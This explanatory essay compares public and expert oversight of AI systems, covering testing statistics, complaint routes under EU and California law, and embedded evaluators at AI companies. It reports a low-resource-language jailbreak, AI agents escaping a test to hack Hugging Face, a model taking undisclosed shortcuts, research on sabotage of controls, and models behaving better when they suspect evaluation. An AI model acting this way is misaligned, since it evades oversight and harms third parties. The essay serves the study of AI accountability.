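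Still, someone has to notice a fault before anyone can measure how often it occurs. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela et al., 2025) distinguishes studies that uncover a risk from studies that measure one. A screenshot can be enough to uncover a risk, but to measure it, the adviser has to ask the question repeatedly, in a new conversation each time, and record every answer.

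Suppose an outsider asks an AI system a question 30 times and gets 30 correct answers. If the real failure rate were 10 per cent, she would get this result only about 4 per cent of the time, so she can reasonably rule out a rate that high. But she can't rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent, because she would then get the same result 21 per cent of the time.

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with that result is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

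| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | (does not apply) |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A chatbot that is nearly always wrong can still answer one question correctly. Experts would need to ask roughly 300,000 questions to be reasonably sure of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

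The bound applies only to what the adviser tested. If she asked one question about irregular pay 300 times, it doesn't cover the same question worded differently. To draw a conclusion about claimants in general, she would need a random sample of what they ask, and for that she would need the logs.

A few failures do not give a precise rate either. Three wrong answers in 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 27 per cent. Suppose she finds six wrong answers in 30, the contractor announces a fix, and she finds one in 30 afterwards. Even if the fix had done nothing, chance would split the seven wrong answers at least this unevenly about 10 per cent of the time.

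Companies also change their models, and testers can misread the changes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou first reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 recognised prime numbers 97.6 per cent of the time in March 2023 and 2.4 per cent in June. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was good at distinguishing primes from other numbers. Including some numbers that were not prime would have revealed this.

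Outsiders could correct that mistake because OpenAI had kept dated versions of the model available to programmers. If every operator did the same and announced each change, testers could tell whether a different result came from an update or from chance. However, old versions keep their security flaws, and running them costs money. The agency could restrict last month's version of the benefits chatbot to test accounts, where it could not mislead a real claimant.

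### Missing tools

Auditors can record 300 answers in a spreadsheet, but for harder work they use software, checklists and databases. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 such tools and interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build auditing tools. The interviewees came from 24 organisations, including technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies.

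Many of the tools help people evaluate a system they have already chosen. Far fewer help with finding harms, communicating results or campaigning for change, the stages where laypeople can contribute most. Only 45 of the 390 tools help people discover harms. They include the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of things that have gone wrong, and Algorithm Tips, which helps reporters find out which algorithms governments use.

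The people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed often adapted existing tools or built their own. They had trouble finding suitable tools, getting uncompromised data and applying consistent standards. The researchers also cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which 62 per cent used existing tools, but only 7 per cent followed a standard framework for the whole audit. If auditors use different methods, a newspaper will struggle to compare two audits of the same product.

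The interviews probably understate the problem for outsiders, because the researchers recruited most participants through their own professional networks, and many participants had employers who could pay to build a tool. A free, shared tool for repeating a question and saving the answers would threaten few trade secrets. But it would make automated querying easier for everyone, including people who want to copy a model, so companies would have some reason to limit its speed.

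### Testers' time, pay and wellbeing

If it takes two minutes to ask a question and check the answer, 300 trials take ten hours. A retired engineer may enjoy that, but a cleaner with irregular shifts cannot easily give up ten hours without pay.

Paying people to examine AI systems can put their benefits at risk. If an organiser paid a cleaner $500 in a month when she had earned $1,100, she would pass the $1,500 limit for housing benefit and could lose it. The organiser would need the benefits agency to agree beforehand not to count the fee. The method of payment also affects what people report. A fee for each fault encourages them to list many trivial ones, while an hourly wage also pays for the dull work of recording correct answers.

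Some tests expose people to disturbing material. In January 2023, Time reported on workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter. Their employer, a contractor called Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and one man described recurring visions after reading such a passage. These workers were labelling text, but red-teamers who try to elicit the same material from a chatbot have to read it too. Organisers can tell people in advance what they may see, let them skip a subject without losing pay, limit their hours and provide counselling. Letting people skip subjects leaves a gap in the results, because the people best able to recognise a veiled insult to their group are also those it hurts most, and some will sensibly choose to avoid it.

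Testing only in English leaves another gap. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got past the model's safeguards for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with under 1 per cent in English. OpenAI has since replaced that model, but a team that tests only in English would still miss a similar fault. Most of the tools that Ojewale and colleagues found were also in English.

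Even a large group of volunteers can lack the right people. If one claimant in 2,000 describes irregular weekly pay to the chatbot, a random group of 500 claimants has a 78 per cent chance of including none. Open invitations may do worse, because people with unpredictable shifts are less likely to volunteer. An organiser could recruit through community centres, unions and advice services instead, but would then hold a list of people with low and irregular earnings. Fraud investigators at the agency might want that list, so the organiser should store names separately from test results and delete the names once everyone has been paid.

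## Who has to act on what the public reports?

Suppose the benefits adviser has asked the chatbot about weekly pay 300 times and counted the wrong answers. She could send her findings to several places, but few would have to reply. The two European rows in this table would apply only if the chatbot were in the European Union.

| Who receives the report | Duty to respond | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The company or agency | Usually none, beyond its own promises | Can correct the system |
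| A public incident database | None | Can publish the report |
| An EU market surveillance authority, which polices products | Must take a complaint into account, but Article 85 of the AI Act sets no deadline | Can order changes, withdraw a product and impose fines |
| An EU data protection authority | Must update the complainant within three months | Can order a company to explain a decision, and fine it |
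| California's Office of Emergency Services | May review a report from the public | Can pass it to other officials; the attorney general can seek a fine |

### What companies do with public input

The organisation that runs a system can correct it faster than anyone else, but it mostly decides for itself whom to listen to. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and asked each about one system. Of these, 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public in developing it, so at least about six in seven of those whose systems affected the public had left it out. While 32 per cent said their system affected people who did not use it, 11 per cent had involved such people.

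Companies consulted their users far more often, but mostly by asking them to try a prototype or test how easy a product was to use, after managers had already settled its purpose. None of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed had chosen a system's aims together with its users or the people it affected. One had warned of serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about bad press.

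Of the survey's 130 respondents, 99 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they are not a random sample of the industry. Its questions covered development, so it does not show how companies treat complaints after a launch. The results do suggest that legal duties matter. Only 28 per cent of respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for involving people, but those who did ranked them second among their reasons.

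The Ada Lovelace Institute found similar obstacles a few years earlier. For *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), its researchers interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts. Public participation took time and money, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and colleagues did not reward it. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, because it might embarrass them or help a competitor. One practitioner recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

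Most of the interviewees were already interested in participation, so the rest of the industry was probably doing less. But the interviews ended in January 2023, before Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public about their models' rules, so they are weak evidence of what those companies do now. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants got no power to make decisions. That was still true of OpenAI's later exercise, in which the company had the final say.

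### How to recognise participation-washing

Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed brought up participation-washing unprompted. The term means consulting people only for appearance's sake. Another interviewee parodied the attitude behind it: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

Groves and colleagues also discuss how Sloane and colleagues distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Labelling data is work, and so is hunting for a chatbot's mistakes. Asking people to do this work is fine if they know what they are agreeing to and get paid. It becomes participation-washing when a company presents the work as a say in how it runs the product.

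Outsiders can check whether a consultation influenced an organisation's decisions if the organisation publishes its plans beforehand. Suppose the benefits agency invites claimants to a meeting about its chatbot. Before the meeting, it publishes its current plan, the decisions still open, and the name of the official who will make them. The claimants ask for a warning about weekly pay, a telephone line staffed by a person, and a count of how many people the chatbot has misled. Afterwards, the agency publishes its answer to each request, with reasons and dates.

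If the agency had already planned a warning and adopts only that, the meeting changed nothing. If it also agrees to count the people it misled, the claimants had some influence, even though they had no vote.

This comparison is not conclusive. An unchanged plan is no sign of bad faith if claimants approved of it, and an agency could accept ten requests about button colours but refuse the one to switch the chatbot off. It therefore matters which decisions were open to change, as well as how many requests succeeded. Arnstein's ladder helps here because it shows whether participants could have insisted on changes.

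### What a usable flaw report contains

An engineer can do little with a message that the chatbot "gets benefits wrong". A flaw report has to let a stranger reproduce the fault and judge how much it matters. The adviser's might look like this:

| Part of the report | What the adviser writes |
|---|---|
| System and date | The housing benefit chatbot on the agency's website, tested 2–6 March |
| Input | A claimant earned $450 last week and asks whether she qualifies; first message of a new conversation |
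| Output | Ineligible, because she earns $1,800 a month |
| Correct result | The chatbot should ask what she earned in the past month, because the limit is $1,500 for that month |
| Frequency | Wrong in 212 of 300 tries; wrong in none of 300 when she gave monthly earnings |
| People affected | Claimants with irregular weekly pay; three known cases, none of whom applied |
| Request | Correct the fault and search the logs for others; she will publish in 45 days |

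People leave out the frequency row more often than any other, and practitioners who read students' red-teaming reports noticed that it was missing. The adviser can leave the contractor to find the cause.

Deciding who should get the report is harder. If the contractor's instructions caused the error, it affects one chatbot. If the underlying model handles irregular pay badly, every agency that uses the model may have the same problem. The adviser cannot tell which is the cause, so she should send the report to the agency, the contractor and the company that made the model, but each could reasonably think another will deal with it.

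Software security has long used coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a weakness tells the makers privately and publishes after an agreed period. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes such reports to all the companies involved, and normally publishes after 45 days whether or not they have fixed the problem. The deadline gives companies a reason to act even where they have no legal duty.

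The same arrangement would suit some AI flaws better than others. A method for getting weapon instructions out of a chatbot should stay secret until the company has blocked it. But nobody can exploit the error about weekly pay, and another claimant may lose her benefit each day it goes unannounced. The agency should put a warning on its website the day it confirms the fault. If it refused, the adviser would have good reason not to wait 45 days before going public.

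### What incident databases count

The adviser can also send her finding to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to. Volunteers and staff review the submissions, most of which are news articles, and group those about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate, largely automated monitor that scans news from around the world for events in which AI caused harm or could plausibly have done so, then classifies them.

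Neither can make a company reply, but both are useful for finding precedents. The adviser could discover that another state's chatbot had made the same mistake, and a lawyer could use an old entry to argue that a company should have known about a risk.

The number of entries does not measure how often AI causes harm, because it also depends on how often people notice harm and journalists write about it. Suppose AI systems harm 1,000 people in one year and 2 per cent of the cases reach a database, adding 20 entries. The next year they harm 800 people, but reporters are more interested and 4 per cent of the cases get in, adding 32 entries, which is a 60 per cent rise even though the number of people harmed fell by 20 per cent.

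A single entry may describe anything from one foolish chatbot reply to a scoring system that wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The databases also do not record how many times people used each system without trouble, so nobody can use them to calculate an incident rate. If a claimant never learns that a chatbot misled her, her case will not appear in either database.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

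The EU's AI Act gives the public a right to complain (Article 85) and a right to an explanation (Article 86). In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable, partly because technical standards and national authorities were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Both articles still apply from the original date of 2 August 2026, because the delays listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113* cover only three sections on "high-risk" systems in another chapter. In practice, people can already use Article 85 for some complaints but cannot yet use Article 86.

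Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be a victim, so an adviser, a newspaper or a charity could complain on a claimant's behalf. The authority must take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. The article does not set a deadline for a reply or entitle the complainant to a decision.

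A complaint must also concern a broken rule, and many of the most relevant rules do not apply yet. The duties on systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, including standards of accuracy, start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a rejected job applicant could not use those duties to complain that the employer's software was inaccurate. She could complain about a breach of the Act's bans, or about a chatbot that did not disclose that it was one. The newest bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or depicts the sexual abuse of children. Somebody who finds that an app has "undressed" her photograph now has clear grounds to complain under Article 85.

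A member of the public also needs an authority to complain to. Market surveillance authorities got their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but only where governments had set them up, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out. The news site Forkast reported that in June only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities. More may have done so since.

### The right to an explanation

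Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

No system legally counts as high-risk yet. In a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that Article 86 could apply before the postponed rules but would have no practical effect, because it would not yet bind anyone. The Commission was describing its proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same classification rules. For uses such as credit and employment, the Article 86 right should therefore begin to have practical effect in December 2027.

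Even then, it would not help someone in the cleaner's position. The chatbot discouraged her from applying, so the agency had no decision to explain.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the article is likely to have a limited effect because Europeans already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

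### The Austrian phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice set out what the GDPR right requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract for about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found CK's finances inadequate. CK asked how the check worked, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. Dun & Bradstreet argued that this would reveal trade secrets.

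The court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. It might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

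The explanation the court had in mind is close to a counterfactual, like the one about the refused borrower's debt. The word "actually" may matter just as much, because it could rule out explanations from software that only imitates the lender's model, as LIME does.

The GDPR also sets deadlines, which Article 85 does not. A company normally has one month to answer a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. If the person complains to the data protection authority, it has to report progress or a result within three months, and the person can go to court if it does not. The process can still be slow. In CK's case, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation, but the Vienna city authority refused to enforce the ruling, and the dispute over that refusal went to the EU's highest court.

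The GDPR right mainly covers decisions that software makes without real human involvement. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 could add the most when a person makes the final decision, such as a manager who rejects an applicant after reading her score.

### California's reporting channel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with disasters that the most advanced AI models might cause. It lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. According to the law database Counsel Stack, the form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's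 internal use of a model, which an outsider often won't know.

The state office must review the reports companies send. It may also review reports from the public, but it has no duty to do so or to tell the person what happened. Companies have to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). Only the attorney general can go to court for a fine, which can reach $1 million per violation.

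SB 53 does not cover most people's complaints about AI. Three of its four types of critical incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophe, such as one that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. CalMatters notes that the law does not apply to systems that governments use to score people or accuse them of fraud, and the office could do nothing for the cleaner under it.

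The threshold also left out an incident that most people would consider serious. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that this did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lower threshold would bring in more warnings, but the office would have to sort through many more trivial reports. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say that the way the state sorts incident reports is one of the choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years.

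Another part of the law may be more useful to the public. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they can be fined for not following it. Anyone can compare the framework with what the company has done, without access to a model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, did this with OpenAI in September 2026. The group alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. The attorney general decides whether to act on the allegation.

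### How many complaints lead to action?

California has not yet published any figures on reports under SB 53. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page. It will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so unreviewed reports from the public will not be counted. It will also be anonymized, so readers will not learn which company's model was involved.

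In the EU, the right to complain under Article 85 is only four months old, and the article does not require authorities to publish figures on complaints or how they handle them. Useful figures would show how many complaints an authority received, how many it investigated, how many led to a change, and how long that took.

Auditors from the state comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for New York City's law on automated hiring tools had received two complaints in two years. The small number of complaints did not mean that employers were obeying the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them never reached the department.

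## How does public oversight compare with auditing by experts?

An adviser who reports that a benefits chatbot is misleading claimants cannot see the logs that would show how many it misled, and most of the people who could correct the chatbot are free to ignore her report. Expert evaluators can sometimes see such records, as well as models that the public cannot use. But they usually need the company's permission, and the company often has a say in what they publish.

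### Four kinds of expert evaluator

A company's own red team can examine every version of a model and talk to the people who built it, but the company pays the team and decides what to publish. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Some companies do publish unflattering results. Google, for example, disclosed a training run in which a model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them, which outsiders would have had no way to discover.

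Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither needs money from the companies whose models it tests. Both still need those companies' cooperation, because they test models under voluntary agreements. The European Commission has more power, because Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models without the company's agreement.

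Companies also bring in outside specialists for particular tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms the company offered them in November 2025. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results. The specialists signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything about the work.

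Embedded evaluators, the newest kind, work inside the company, ideally with the access of an employee. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun work at Anthropic. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

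In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Critics thought the arrangement fell well short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the staff's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

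### Who pays, and who can edit the report

| Evaluator and company | Who pays | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside specialists at OpenAI, 2025 terms | OpenAI, unless they decline | Mostly models meant for release, with more when a test needs it | OpenAI reviews and approves |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto a report, but can remove certain kinds of information |
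| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR's | Accenture has more limited rights to publish than METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models for six weeks, including at least one that only staff can use | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models that only staff can use |

OpenAI can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. Under these terms, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. But OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something has weakened its report.

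From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how quickly its models were improving. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

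Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but cannot tell whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently. ProPublica, by contrast, had published its COMPAS data, which allowed an outsider to find the mistake in it.

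### What only experts can test

Some tests would be too dangerous to open to the public. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology specialists versions of the models that answer any request, however harmful. The specialists tested their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the answers would help a novice. A layperson could not have told a working laboratory method from a plausible one that fails, and releasing these versions to the public would have created the danger OpenAI wanted to measure.

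Experts can also look for sabotage in models that the public cannot use. Apollo Research uses "sabotage" to mean a model covertly undermining its developer's controls on it or its successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewards sabotage, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

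Anyone who tests only the finished product cannot assess the third of these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a final test before release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before customers do, and the risk also depends on whether the company monitors that use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

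Even specialists cannot repeat every experiment. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outside specialists to review its method and results instead. It changed the final procedure in response and recorded which recommendations it had adopted. Such reviewers can spot a poor method but have to trust that the company followed it as described.

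### Narrow questions and dependence

An audit covers only the conditions the auditor tested. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of image-recognition software that remains accurate when a tester adds random specks to the pictures but may still fail in fog.

Embedded evaluators also ask a narrow range of questions. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, and METR has mostly studied catastrophic risks. Both could do this work perfectly without learning that a state agency's chatbot wrongly multiplies weekly pay by four. If the contractor's instructions caused that error, the company that made the model would have no trace of it.

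Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it is powerless because Anthropic can withdraw whatever it has granted METR. An accountant might have to give up an audit over ties like those METR has disclosed. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

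Accenture's position is even more awkward. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that no organisation uses Anthropic's coding tool on a larger scale than Accenture does. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In a May review, METR (2026) found inadequate support for a conclusion in one of Anthropic's risk reports and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from that summer's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. These criticisms suggest that METR was not trying only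 to please Anthropic. It is harder to know what METR would do if a finding threatened both a major release and METR's own future access, or how Anthropic would respond.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is a poor guide to real behaviour if the model recognises it and behaves better. Alignment evaluations, for example, test whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

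A model that cheats less when it suspects a test could badly mislead a tester. Suppose a model cheats on 10 per cent of tasks it believes are real but only 1 per cent of those it suspects are tests, and that it suspects 96 per cent of tests. In 1,000 tests, it would cheat about ten times among the 960 it suspected and about four times among the other 40. The tester would see about 14 cases of cheating, but the model would cheat about 100 times in 1,000 real tasks.

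The institute's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and act as it would have anyway. But the figure does make good behaviour in such a test weaker evidence than it used to be.

Ordinary use partly avoids the problem. The cleaner who types in last week's earnings wants to know about her housing benefit, and nothing in her message looks like a test designed to tempt the chatbot into misbehaving. Her conversation therefore shows how the chatbot behaves outside a test, as do the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to hand over in the copyright case and the chats that users donate to a newsroom.

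A layperson who sets out to test a chatbot loses this advantage. If the adviser enters the same question 300 times about an invented claimant, the model may also identify that as a test. This probably matters little for a mistake about weekly pay, which the chatbot has no reason to hide, but much more for deception or sabotage, where a model's behaviour may depend on whether it detects signs of being observed.

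Ordinary users are also badly placed to notice sabotage. If an agent secretly weakens a safety check, its work can still look finished to the user, and few users give a chatbot tasks where it could do this. Only a company's own staff use its most capable models. Experts can partly overcome these limits by examining records of real use, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI, or by replaying real conversations with personal details removed, but they would still need the company to give them those records.

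### Expert and public routes side by side

| | Outside experts | Users and newsrooms | Courts | Citizens' panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased models, training records, some staff | Outputs, and documents that reporters obtain | Documents, logs and sworn testimony relevant to one dispute | What witnesses and organisers present |
| Independence | Some refuse payment, but most need permission | Mostly no tie to the maker, though some newsrooms have deals or disputes with AI companies | Judges have no stake; each side pays its own experts | Members have no stake, but organisers choose the question |
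| Failures found | Dangerous abilities, sabotage, weak safeguards | Everyday errors, offensive outputs, unequal treatment | Harm to particular people, and what a company knew | None directly; members judge which failures matter most |
| Speed | Six weeks to four months | An afternoon to two years | Often years | About a week of hearings |
| Cost | Months of specialists' wages | From a few hours of unpaid time to a long investigation | $55,000 for 100 hours of one expert's time | £18,000 in jurors' fees for the two British juries |
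| Authority | Can publish and warn directors | Can publish | Can order disclosure and compensation | Usually advises |
| Accountability | Disclose conflicts; answer to their funders | Others can repeat a published test | A higher court can overturn a ruling | The body that commissioned the panel has to defend the decision |

The figures for speed and cost come from particular cases. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Apollo's lasts four months, which for a team of six amounts to two years of one person's work. The newsroom figure of two years is the time ProPublica spent on COMPAS. The jurors' fees exclude the cost of recruiting them, hiring rooms and preparing witnesses.

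Speed also depends on when oversight begins. An embedded evaluator can examine a model before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas users start only after the launch and courts usually start after someone has been harmed. But a user who notices an error can publish it that evening, while Transluce has to show OpenAI its report before publishing it.

Outside experts have less authority than the word "auditor" suggests. Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and readers of the public version cannot fill that committee's role. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce can take the dispute to the committee, but neither Transluce nor the adviser can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Courts and regulators have that kind of power, though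 they lack Transluce's access to the company.

Accountability is the hardest thing to compare. If an adviser makes a mistake when questioning a chatbot, another person can ask it the same questions and correct her. Only Anthropic and METR can notice if METR misjudges redacted evidence. Experts with deep access therefore need more outside checks than people whose tests anyone can repeat.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

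Experts seldom examine the same system as the people it makes decisions about. Both groups examined Smart Check, a model Amsterdam developed to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an account of the project in 2025, after the city gave them unusually full access to it.

The city knew how much harm unfair fraud detection had done elsewhere in the Netherlands. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and postcode. The engineers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

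Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral, because other facts about applicants can be related to nationality. When the engineers tested the first version, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. In response, they reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others.

A common way of doing this is to give some cases more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch people, and past investigators found a problem with 40 of the Dutch and 60 of the others, or 50 per cent overall. The engineers can count each of the 60 non-Dutch cases with a problem as 50/60, or 0.83 of a case, and each of the 40 without one as 50/40, or 1.25. They do the reverse for the Dutch cases. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 50 per cent, and the model is less likely to treat facts associated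 with nationality as signs of a problem.

After the reweighting, Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at similar rates. The model was ready for a trial by the city's own technical standard.

The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare policy, had a different objection. Its 15 members, who included welfare recipients and their advocates, feared discrimination, but they also objected to any system that approached people in need with suspicion. Reducing the error rate or suspecting everyone equally could not have resolved that second objection.

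The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 and ran about 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias returned, but this time Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The city had also hoped to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project.

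The engineers discovered two things that the council could not have. They measured an imbalance that no single applicant would have noticed, and the pilot showed that their correction did not remain effective on new applications. One possible reason is that reweighting balances the records of people the city investigated in the past, and new applicants may differ from them. In a pilot of this size, some of the differences between groups could also be due to chance.

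The council noticed that the bias tests didn't address whether the city should flag people for investigation at all. The tests compared errors between groups, on the assumption that the city would flag somebody and that more investigation was a reasonable response to the risk of a wrong payment.

The Smart Check case is better evidence for careful testing than for the power of participation. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check after it failed by the city's own standards. If the pilot had gone well, the council's objection would have been just as strong, but the city could have overruled it because the council could only advise.

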